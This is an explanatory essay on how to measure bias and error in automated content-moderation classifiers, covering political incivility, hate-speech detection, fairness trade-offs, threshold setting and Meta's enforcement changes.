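Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, applied an AI classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found a 23 per cent increase in incivility over a decade. This finding depends on whether the classifier recognises political incivility, and whether it does so equally well for both parties.

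Perspective did badly at the first of these tasks, with an F1 of at most 0.33 in the test on congressional tweets that Hartmann and colleagues cite. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A classifier with perfect recall and 20 per cent precision has an F1 score of 0.33, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.60. A classifier that catches half the uncivil tweets and is correct in a quarter of its flags has the same F1 score. An F1 of 0.33 therefore shows that a classifier performs badly, but not whether it flags too much or too little, or whether its mistakes fall equally on both parties or almost entirely on one.

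Differences in how often the parties are flagged are no easier to interpret. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, to score posts by American legislators. At a threshold of 0.82, Detoxify flagged 0.8 per cent of their tweets. About 47.1 per cent of Democratic legislators and 32.6 per cent of Republicans had at least one flagged tweet. This gap could mean that the classifier is biased against Democrats or that Democrats are ruder.

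A difference between parties in the share of legislators flagged at least once may only reflect how much they post, because people who post more have more chances to be flagged. If each tweet has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged, a legislator with 200 tweets has an 18 per cent chance of at least one flag, and one with 1,000 tweets has a 63 per cent chance. A fair comparison would require measuring the share of each party's tweets that the classifier flagged, then checking how many of those flags were right.

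*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared human incivility ratings of segments from Fox, MSNBC and the public broadcaster PBS with Perspective's scores for the transcripts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.51 for segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Perspective's scores rose with the human ratings mostly on Fox. It missed the subtle, snarky comments on MSNBC and wrongly rated PBS as significantly more uncivil than MSNBC.

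Fox's audience is mainly conservative and MSNBC's mainly liberal, so a moderator using these scores would catch more of the incivility on the conservative channel. Perspective recognised open insults better than sarcasm, and the programmes differed in which they used, so it could produce this gap without detecting anyone's politics. The study is from 2021 and covers television speech, which Perspective wasn't built to score, so the same gap may not exist in online comments.

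In the debate over immigration, the same weakness could favour the other side. Snurb (2024) reports in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* that Patrícia Rossini tested classifiers against hand-coded tweets about immigration. The classifiers gave their highest scores to profanity and insults and low scores to discrimination. Moderation based on these scores would disadvantage whichever side swears more. For example, a supporter of immigration who swears at the government would be more likely to have a post removed than an opponent who calmly argues that immigrants deserve fewer rights.

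### From unequal removals to political bias

People who accuse a platform of political bias usually begin with the number of posts it removed or accounts it suspended. To get from that number to bias, they need four steps:

1. The platform removes a larger share of one party's posts than of the other's.
2. The two parties break the rule equally often.
3. The classifier must therefore make different errors on the two parties' posts.
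4. It makes those errors because of the opinions that the posts express.

Anyone with the data can check the first step. The second often goes unstated, and it may well be false.

Törnberg and Chueri provide some of the best evidence against it in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025). They had GPT-4.1 score 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). The table shows the share that scored at least 2, which they call severe incivility.

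| Party family | 2017 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist and radical right | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| Radical left | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| Social democratic | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Conservative | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Green and left | 0.9% | 3.4% |

As the comparison of dialects showed, a classifier with the same error rates for everyone still flags a larger share of posts from a group that breaks the rule more often. For example, a site that forbids severe incivility might use a classifier that catches 65 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other tweets, whoever wrote them. If the later figures are the true rates, the classifier will flag 9.1 per cent of the radical right's tweets and 3.8 per cent of the conservatives'.

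The differences in incivility also don't follow a simple left-right pattern. Conservatives were more civil than social democrats, and the same classifier would flag the social democrats more. Governing parties had 38 per cent lower odds of severe incivility than opposition parties. A platform that enforced one rule perfectly could therefore remove more posts from one party before an election and more from its rival afterwards.

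Törnberg and Chueri checked GPT-4.1 against four human coders, who labelled about 1,200 tweets without seeing its scores. It had a precision of 84 per cent and caught 65 per cent of severe incivility, for an F1 of 0.73. When it disagreed with the coders about radical-right tweets, it mostly scored them lower than they did. By the coders' standards, then, it doesn't seem to have been biased against the radical right, and the real gap may be wider than the table shows. The model saw only the text of each tweet, so party names can't have influenced its scores directly.

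Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the gap. Tweets about migration had 62 per cent higher odds of severe incivility than average, and those about the economy had 36 per cent lower. A party that talks mostly about migration could therefore look uncivil just because of its subject. But Törnberg and Chueri found no sign that the link between populism and incivility was concentrated in migration or any other topic, although their estimates for single topics were imprecise.

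Unequal removals therefore do not prove that a classifier is biased, but they do not show that it is fair either. If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the radical right's permitted tweets instead of 1 per cent, it would flag 10.9 per cent of that family's tweets instead of 9.1. Someone who saw only the removals could not tell how much of the figure came from rule-breaking and how much from classifier error. A platform that answers every complaint by saying that one side breaks the rules more often is making the same mistake as critics who infer bias from removals alone.

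### Whether the rule is neutral

The parties may break a rule at different rates because of what the rule counts as a violation. For example, Törnberg and Chueri instructed GPT-4.1 to judge an author's manner and ignore whether the claim was true or agreeable. But they also put "calls for expulsion of an entire group" in the most severe category, alongside threats and dehumanising language. A politician who politely proposed expelling every member of some group would therefore get the top score because of the policy itself.

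Other parts of the instructions probably affect other parties more. Calling an opponent a racist or an extremist is scored 2, as is the sentence "The minister is incompetent". Left-wing parties may call opponents racist or extremist more often, and any opposition party has reason to call a minister incompetent. The top category also includes "vermin" and "they should be killed", words nobody needs to argue for a policy. The published figures don't break down each party's total by clause, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from abuse and how much from position.

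One way to test a rule is to ask whether people who hold an opinion can state it in full without breaking the rule. Under a rule against insults, someone can still call for far less immigration, even if that camp loses more posts because more of its members insult people. But a rule against calls for expulsion leaves someone who wants to expel a group no way to state that view. A site may have excellent reasons for such a rule, but it should defend it as a decision about content, not as a neutral standard of politeness.

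Before running the matched pairs through a classifier, the operator can ask people who know the rule and hold opposing views whether it allows each civil sentence. If both sides agree that the rule allows both the "fewer" and the "more" sentences, a difference in the classifier's results is a fault in the classifier. If they agree that the rule forbids one side's opinion, the rule itself restricts viewpoints, and retraining the model would not fix that.

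Testing the fourth step in the argument also requires real posts. Perspective's trouble with MSNBC's sarcasm would produce different error rates for liberal and conservative speakers, but matched pairs would not reveal this because they give both sides the same insult. An operator should also collect real posts from each camp, have raters from both camps label them under the written rule, and compare the error rates. Raters should come from both camps because Pofcher and colleagues found that people of different parties often label the same comment differently. If the classifier treats matched pairs alike but makes more mistakes on one camp's real posts, the cause is more likely style or subject, and the operator can start by adding examples of the language it misclassifies.

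## Setting the threshold between wrongful removals and missed abuse

Even a carefully tested classifier will give some permitted posts higher scores than some forbidden ones, so the operator has to decide which mistakes to accept. The table shows what happens at three thresholds to eight invented comments, four of which break a site's rule against hate speech.

| Score | Breaks the rule? | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.50 |
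|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.91 | No | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.86 | Yes | Left up | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.78 | Yes | Left up | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.70 | No | Left up | Left up | Flagged |
| 0.62 | No | Left up | Left up | Flagged |
| 0.55 | Yes | Left up | Left up | Flagged |
| 0.30 | No | Left up | Left up | Left up |

At a threshold of 0.90, the site misses three hateful comments and wrongly flags one permitted comment. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 catches two more hateful comments without any new wrongful flags, so 0.75 is the better choice here. Lowering it to 0.50 catches the last hateful comment but wrongly flags two more permitted ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the missed comment is and what happens to people whose comments the site flags.

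### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of the comments in the table are hateful, but on a real platform hardly any are. Suppose 0.7 per cent of a million posts, or 7,000, are hateful. A classifier that catches 80 per cent of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag 5,600 hateful posts and 19,860 permitted ones. Only 22 per cent of its 25,460 flags are correct, and it misses 1,400 hateful posts.

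Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If half the million posts were hateful, the same classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of 98 per cent. A vendor that tests its product on a collection full of abuse can therefore truthfully report a much higher precision than its customers will get. On the original million posts, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.14 per cent, down from 2 per cent, to reach even 80 per cent precision while catching 80 per cent of the hate.

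### A day of real tweets

The figure of 0.7 per cent comes from HateDay, a dataset that Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *HATEDAY*. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from the roughly 375 million posted in 24 hours in September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators used detailed guidelines to label each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4 per cent of the tweets, but agreement is easier to reach when most tweets are plainly harmless.

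The researchers measured classifiers by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of hate caught. Across the models they tested, the mean score was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on academic hate-speech datasets and 9.4 per cent on the real tweets.

Some of this drop comes from the difference in base rates. A system that scored posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of posts that are hateful, which is under 1 per cent on HateDay and about 77 per cent on the HateCheck templates in Wang and Song's swap test. The classifiers were therefore much better than chance on real tweets, and their HateCheck results were less remarkable than they look. But many of the flags a site acts on will still be wrong.

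The 9.4 per cent also includes two small general language models that did badly. Perspective alone averaged about 18 per cent on HateDay. The table shows its average precision in each language.

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
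| Indonesian | 65.5% | Not available | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Turkish (which Perspective does not support) | 31.4% | Not available | 6.5% |

English did badly even though developers have more labelled data for it than for any other language. Tonneau and colleagues found that the amount of labelled data did not predict performance. Performance correlated at 0.76 with how closely the groups attacked in academic datasets matched those attacked in real tweets. Attacks on political groups made up much of the hate in English but were rare in the academic datasets. In India, where 41 per cent of hate was religious, the match was better and Perspective's average precision was 42.9 per cent. However, the correlation rests on only 12 samples, and India also had the most hate, at 1.7 per cent of tweets, which by itself raises average precision.

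In Nigeria, a model trained on Nigerian tweets reached 30.9 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for Perspective. The Nigerian model had an advantage because its training labels followed some of the same guidelines as HateDay's, but such a large gap still suggests that local training data is useful.

### Offensive posts and political ones

Many of the wrong flags were on offensive tweets, which insult or swear at someone without attacking a group, such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool". Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. They made up an average of 32.3 per cent of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each sample, and outnumbered the hateful ones among them in English and Arabic. A site that bans all personal abuse would count many of these flags as correct.

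Classifiers also wrongly flagged tweets that quoted hate and replies that made little sense without the post they answered. One wrongly flagged tweet was "emigration is a catastrophy", which the researchers say would have been hateful with a few letters changed. They presumably mean that "immigration is a catastrophe" is hate speech. Many sites would call that a contested opinion, so some of what HateDay counts as missed hate may be speech that a site would want to leave up.

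In 10 of the 12 samples, political attacks made up a larger share of the hate that classifiers missed than of all hate. HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful, although most platforms' hate-speech rules don't protect political parties. Tonneau and colleagues want developers to collect more examples of political hate, but warn that developers must separate these clearly from political criticism. Otherwise, a classifier trained to catch more political hate could also remove more legitimate argument.

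### A stronger model on the same day's tweets

The HateDay models date from 2024. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample from the same day and added GPT-5.1. It counted only tweets that Twitter's own policy defined as hateful, and found a prevalence of 0.29 per cent across the eight languages. Much of the difference from HateDay's 0.7 per cent probably comes from leaving out attacks on political groups. The narrower definition also makes precision harder to achieve, because a smaller share of tweets is hateful.

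GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate, but with very low precision. Perspective ranked tweets better than the open-source classifiers in all eight languages, but it could not catch a large share of the hate with high precision at any threshold. Among the top 0.5 per cent of tweets by score, 38 per cent were offensive but not hateful.

GPT-5.1 might have done better with a fuller policy. It got only a short definition with a few kinds of example, and had to answer with a single digit. Detailed rules helped the models in the Bluesky experiment, though that sample was small and not limited to hate speech. But the annotators of the Twitter sample agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful (a kappa of 0.50), which limits how well any model can do here.

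### Why groups cannot be equal on every measure

Prevalence also causes trouble when an operator compares groups. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives an equation that holds for any classifier:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of permitted posts that the classifier flags.
- p is the prevalence, the share of all posts that break the rule.
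- PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision, the share of flags that are right.
- TPR (true-positive rate) is the share of forbidden posts that the classifier catches, or 1 minus the false-negative rate.

The equation follows from comparing wrong flags with correct ones. Correct flags make up p × TPR of all posts, and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so a precision of 80 per cent means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Therefore (1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV, and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the equation.

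HateDay found that 1.7 per cent of tweets in India and 0.2 per cent in Kenya were hateful. The table is based on a hypothetical classifier that catches 70 per cent of hateful tweets with 80 per cent precision in both countries.

| Per million tweets | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 17,000 | 2,000 |
| Hateful and flagged | 11,900 | 1,400 |
| Permitted but flagged | 2,975 | 350 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
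| False-positive rate | 0.30% | 0.035% |

One flag in five is wrong in each country, but a permitted tweet is almost nine times as likely to be flagged in India as in Kenya. The operator could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging more permitted tweets in Kenya. If the classifier still caught 70 per cent of Kenyan hate speech, precision there would fall to about 32 per cent, meaning that about two in three flags would be wrong. This conflict between equal precision and equal false-positive rates would disappear only if hate speech were equally common in both countries or the classifier were perfect.

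Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to equalising false-positive rates at all, because a group's rate depends on how risky the rest of the group is. In moderation, the rate similarly depends on what else the group posts. If a group's members start posting twice as many permitted messages, and all the extra ones are birthday greetings that no classifier would flag, the group's false-positive rate halves, even though the site wrongly removes the same number of their posts as before.

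This objection is strongest when a score means the same thing for every group, a property called calibration. Among posts that a calibrated classifier scores around 0.8, about 80 per cent break the rule, whoever wrote them. An operator can check this by having people who know each group's dialect label 100 such posts from that group. If 80 of one group's posts break the rule but only 50 of the other's do, the classifier scores the second group's posts too high, and the operator should fix that. If the proportions match across the range of scores, any remaining gap in false-positive rates comes from differences in what the groups post.

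The dialect tests found signs of miscalibration. The score of 0.95 for "I saw his ass yesterday" does not reflect how often African American English speakers post abuse. An operator who finds a gap between dialects should therefore check calibration before attributing the gap to different rates of abuse.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold is easy to explain and needs no information about who is speaking. If the scores are calibrated, the site also requires equally strong evidence before acting against anyone. But if they are not calibrated, the threshold is stricter for some people than for others, as happened to German speakers with Perspective.

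The alternative is to set a threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with two groups and calibrated scores.

| | Group A, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| False-negative rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Precision | 73.1% | 68.5% | About 54% |

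The last precision figure follows from Chouldechova's equation. Lowering group B's threshold makes both error rates nearly equal across the two groups, but nobody in group A is better off. The site now wrongly flags almost three times as many of group B's permitted posts as before, and nearly half of its flags on that group are wrong. The example uses a far higher prevalence than any platform has, but the same thing can happen wherever an operator equalizes error rates by treating one group worse.

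Raising group A's threshold would equalise the false-positive rates without wrongly flagging anyone new, but the classifier would miss more of the abuse that members of group A write, including abuse of one another.

To use a different threshold for each speaker group, a site also has to know which group each speaker belongs to. Most users don't state their race or religion, and dialect models predict race poorly, so a site that relied on these predictions would apply the wrong threshold to many people. It would also keep sensitive guesses about its users, and abusers could imitate a dialect to get the more lenient threshold.

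None of this applies to language, which the site can usually identify from the post. Separate thresholds for each language are therefore much easier to defend, particularly when they correct for a known fault such as Perspective's high scores for German text. Thresholds for each target group don't require knowing the speaker's identity either. A site could use a lower threshold for posts about a minority whose abuse the classifier tends to miss, but it would then remove more harmless posts by members of that minority about themselves.

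Setting a separate threshold well takes a lot of labelling. The 20,000 Kenyan tweets in HateDay included only 31 hateful ones. If a classifier caught 22 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 53 to 84 per cent. An operator can find more hateful posts by labelling only those with high scores, but won't learn how many hateful posts have low scores.

### Setting the threshold by severity

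An operator can also set thresholds according to the harm each mistake would do. Let q be the chance that a post breaks the rule, M the harm of leaving it up if it does, and W the harm of removing it if it doesn't. Removal is the better choice when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × W, which means when

q > W / (W + M).

If leaving up a threat does nine times as much harm as wrongly removing a post, the site should remove a post once the probability that it is a threat reaches 0.1. If leaving up a mild insult does only a quarter as much harm as a wrongful removal, the site should remove a post only once the probability that it is an insult reaches 0.8. Both thresholds could be lower if the site only asked the writer to reconsider, because a mistake would then do much less harm.

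This method makes the operator state its priorities, and it allows more contested opinions, which people seldom express as threats. It also concentrates removals on the most extreme hate, where Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators agreed most.

The formula needs a calibrated probability that the post breaks the rule, and a Perspective score isn't one. The site also needs a way to tell severe posts from mild ones, such as the separate category for threatening hate in OpenAI's endpoint. M and W are the hardest values to set. The Oversight Board's members could not agree on how much harm two videos would do, so a site can't expect its users to agree on a number. A high threshold for mild insults also mostly hurts the people who receive many of them.

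In practice, platforms might not base removals on severity. Five months after the sampled day, only 20.4 per cent of the hateful tweets were gone, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than others. However, the sample had only 60 violent hateful tweets, so the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. The tweets still up included open calls for mass violence.

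### Sending the middle scores to people

A site can set two thresholds instead of one. It automatically removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up posts below the lower one, and has people review those in between. In the earlier example of a million posts, suppose 1,000 of the 25,460 flagged posts score above the upper threshold and 900 of those are hateful. Automatic removal then takes down 100 permitted posts instead of 19,860. Moderators have to check the other 24,460 flagged posts. If three moderators check each post and each moderator checks 100 posts an hour, the review takes about 734 hours of work, or 92 eight-hour shifts.

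Classifiers are better suited to selecting posts for human review than to deciding alone what to remove. In the 2026 study, the highest-scoring 3.2 per cent of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. Finding the rest requires reviewing many more tweets. In HateDay, reviewing the highest-scoring 1 per cent caught only 20 to 40 per cent of the hate in most samples. Catching more than 80 per cent meant reviewing at least 10 per cent of all tweets, which in English was 5.1 million a day.

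To lower the cost of moderation, Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets by hate score multiplied by log(1 + e), where e is the number of likes, replies and shares a tweet received in its first ten minutes. Two thirds of hateful tweets had received none by then, while 11 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the engagement. Moderators could therefore prevent most people from seeing hate by reviewing a small share of it.

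The researchers estimated that preventing 80 per cent of engagement with hate in all eight languages would cost 7.9 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue, while reviewing 80 per cent of hateful tweets would cost 16.6 per cent. For English alone, preventing 80 per cent of engagement would cost about 1.3 per cent, well below the maximum fine of 10 per cent of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. These estimates assume three reviewers per tweet, more than many platforms use, but they cover only wages. They also assume that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see and act before anyone else engages with it.

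Human review can also be unequal. In the simulation, the number of moderators the company reported in 2023 was enough to prevent an average of 24.5 per cent of engagement with hate across six languages. Engagement fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. An operator could set the same thresholds for every language and still protect Arabic speakers far less if it had no moderators to read the Arabic posts that scored between those thresholds.

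Reviewers also make mistakes, sometimes the same ones as the classifier, as Lee and colleagues found with posts about racism. Reading abuse all day can harm reviewers, and they never see coded hatred that scores below the lower threshold.

### Meta demands more confidence

In January 2025 Meta raised its threshold for automated removals and narrowed what its filters look for. Mark Zuckerberg said that the filters "take down a lot of content that they shouldn't", according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. They would focus on illegal and severe violations and need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report the post.

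Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of items a day. That implies a precision of 80 to 90 per cent. Meta raised thresholds, required more than one review before some removals, and switched off some systems that made too many mistakes.

Meta has since said that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75 per cent on a weekly basis. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, which were more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91 and 92 per cent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). However, Meta's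 *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

Social Media Today objects that Meta lets through posts its systems could have removed and presents this as a success. A rough calculation supports part of this. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta's automated removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. If 15 per cent of removals were wrong before and 9 per cent after, wrongful removals fell from 5.25 million to 1.55 million, or by 70 per cent. They would have fallen by 51 per cent even if the error rate had stayed at 15 per cent. Most of the reduction would therefore have come from removing fewer posts rather than from more accurate decisions, though users whose posts stayed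 up benefited either way.

Meta calculates precision from samples of the content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025), so the figure doesn't measure how much abuse the company left up. The published figures also combine many kinds of violation and don't separate speaker groups. An overall precision of 91 per cent is therefore compatible with a much lower figure for hate speech, or for posts in one dialect.

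Meta tracks abuse left up by publishing the share of content views that violate its rules. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 to about 0.09 per cent in the same period, and rose again in the second quarter. Meta attributed the second rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By mid-2026 the figure was 0.20–0.21 per cent, about three times the level before the change. However, Meta had meanwhile changed how its reviewers label samples, and it attributed the latest increase to real-world events. Graphic content is also a different problem from hostile speech.

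The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found a much larger increase. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the group analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. The sample had 2.2 million comments from before the change and 5.6 million from after, so the raw counts would have risen even if people had behaved as before. The last two columns of the table adjust for this.

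| Kind of comment | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

The number of threats and hateful comments rose about fourfold, while their share of all comments rose by about 70 per cent. The share of bullying did not change. The counts matter more to the lawmakers, who received four times as many threats. The shares are a better guide to how well Meta's filters worked, but they may have risen for other reasons. For example, Meta had begun recommending more political content, which may have attracted angrier commenters.

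The CCDH used language models to find the abuse and reported an accuracy of about 79 per cent. This probably means that 79 per cent of the flagged comments its researchers checked were abusive. If the models had been wrong about 21 per cent of all comments, they would have made over a million mistakes on the later sample, far more than the about 77,500 comments in the table.

Meta told Wired that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. That could be true even if the CCDH is right, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Meta also measures prevalence against its current rules, so the insults it began to permit in January 2025 no longer count towards its figure for hate speech.

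## Checking the system in use on a platform

A classifier can do well on all these tests and still be part of a system that treats groups unequally, because users and moderators also affect which posts are removed. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 permitted posts on a site where moderators check only what users report. Users report 2 per cent of the first group's posts and 10 per cent of the second's, perhaps because some users dislike the second group. If moderators wrongly remove 5 per cent of the permitted posts they check from each group, the first group loses 10 posts and the second loses 50.

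User reports have mattered more at Meta since January 2025, when it began waiting for them before acting on less severe violations. Some reports are malicious. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites research on organised campaigns to report sex workers and LGBTQ+ people until a platform silences or bans them.

Account penalties can turn a small difference in error rates into a large difference in the risk of suspension. Suppose a site suspends anyone with three flagged posts, and two people each write 50 permitted posts. Assume also that the classifier's mistakes are independent and nobody appeals. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of posts like the first person's, that person has an 8 per cent chance of suspension. If it wrongly flags 4 per cent of posts like the second person's, the chance is 32 per cent.

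The choice of moderators also affects how much moderation helps each group. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used the opinions of 16,221 Americans on whether sites should remove comments taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women wanted slightly more of the same comments removed than men did (33 per cent against 30), and Asian respondents wanted the most removed (39 per cent). Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of 20 respondents and measured how much these teams would reduce the toxicity each group perceived. When men's share of the team rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 to 12 per cent. Black respondents got the smallest reduction of any racial group even when the team matched the US population.

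These respondents gave personal opinions, whereas a company's moderators apply its rule. Detailed guidelines greatly reduced disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The simulation also does not penalize removing permitted comments, so a team that removes more of everything looks better.

### What users say platforms removed

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The table shows the share who said yes.

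| Group | Content taken down | Account taken down |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |

Black participants reported losing accounts more often than white participants (16 per cent against 10), but the two groups did not differ significantly in reports of lost content. Penalties that magnify small differences would produce this pattern, though the survey can't confirm the cause. After adjusting for age, income and other traits, the odds of losing an account were 4.0 times as high for trans people as for others, 2.9 times as high for conservatives as for moderates, and 2.5 times as high for Black people as for white people.

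A second survey asked 207 conservative, trans or Black people what content of theirs sites had removed. Political content was about equally common in all three groups, at 21 to 24 per cent. Other answers from conservatives included plainly false information (20 per cent) and hate speech (10 per cent). Among trans participants, 21 per cent described content that a site had removed as "adult" although it seemed to follow the rules, and 15 per cent had criticised or insulted a dominant group such as men or white people. Among Black participants, 11 per cent had written about racism or racial justice.

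Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost content that broke the rules, while trans and Black people often lost content that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Their conclusion is plausible and fits the later finding that platforms silence posts about racism. But the researchers could not see the posts and judged them from the participants' descriptions. They also disclose that they are all politically liberal, which may have affected how they coded conservatives' answers.

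The first survey also asked only about removals that people disagreed with. Someone who rejects a site's rules will report more of these than someone who accepts them, even if the site treats both alike. The survey oversampled several groups and did not ask how much anyone posted, so its percentages are not error rates. About a fifth of those who described lost content blamed a volunteer moderator, and much of the trans participants' "adult" content was pictures. The survey is therefore evidence that these groups experience moderation differently, but only weak evidence about toxicity classifiers.

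A platform's rules can also change, so that a post that once broke them no longer does. Facebook removed one conservative's post saying that he hated LGBT people, and the researchers counted this as hate speech. Meta dropped "I hate" from its list of forbidden expressions of contempt in January 2025, so removing the same post now might be a false positive.

Haimson and colleagues cite two earlier findings that bear more directly on what platforms did. A pair of studies of comments under political videos on YouTube attributed heavier moderation under right-leaning videos to more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. They found no sign that YouTube moderated the two sides differently because of their politics. In 2019, Facebook's own researchers found that a proposed automated system for Instagram would be 50 per cent more likely to disable a Black person's account than a white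 person's. Managers stopped the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The difference gave the company good reason to check whether the bans were wrong, though it doesn't prove that they were.

### Arabic and Hebrew

A platform can also treat groups unequally by running a classifier for only one of them. After fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The review, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), found that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and had left up more content that broke its rules in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

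The lack of a Hebrew classifier helps explain why Meta missed abuse in Hebrew. BSR gave other reasons for the wrongful removals in Arabic. Meta may have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to moderators who didn't know the dialect, and its rules on terrorist organisations affected Arabic speakers more. BSR found no deliberate bias. It had access to Meta's staff and data, but the public version of its report gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were.

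Meta said in 2022 that it had launched a Hebrew classifier, but the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta was not using it on Instagram comments. The Journal also reported that Meta required only 25 per cent certainty, down from 80 per cent, to hide a comment from the Palestinian territories. If those percentages were calibrated, three in four comments exactly at the new threshold would have been within Meta's rules.

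The AI systems that Meta announced in March 2026 work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while the previous ones covered about 80 languages. Fewer languages should therefore lack a classifier. But Meta has not published accuracy by language, and the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested did little better than chance in Arabic.

### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

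Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced people on about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90 per cent by the end of the year.

Meta says its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10 per cent more violations. It hasn't published the error rates behind these percentages. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and human reviewers make 900 right removals and 100 wrong ones, the new systems would make 990 right removals and 87 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 90 to about 92 per cent, a smaller improvement than Meta's two percentages suggest.

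Total mistakes can also fall while mistakes on one group's posts rise. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes on posts in standard English and 100 on posts in African American English, and the new system makes 700 and 170. The total falls by 13 per cent, but mistakes on African American English rise by 70 per cent. The same could happen to posts expressing a particular political viewpoint. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company checks each model for fairness before using it, but gives no results by group. The early successes it lists concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, not hate speech.

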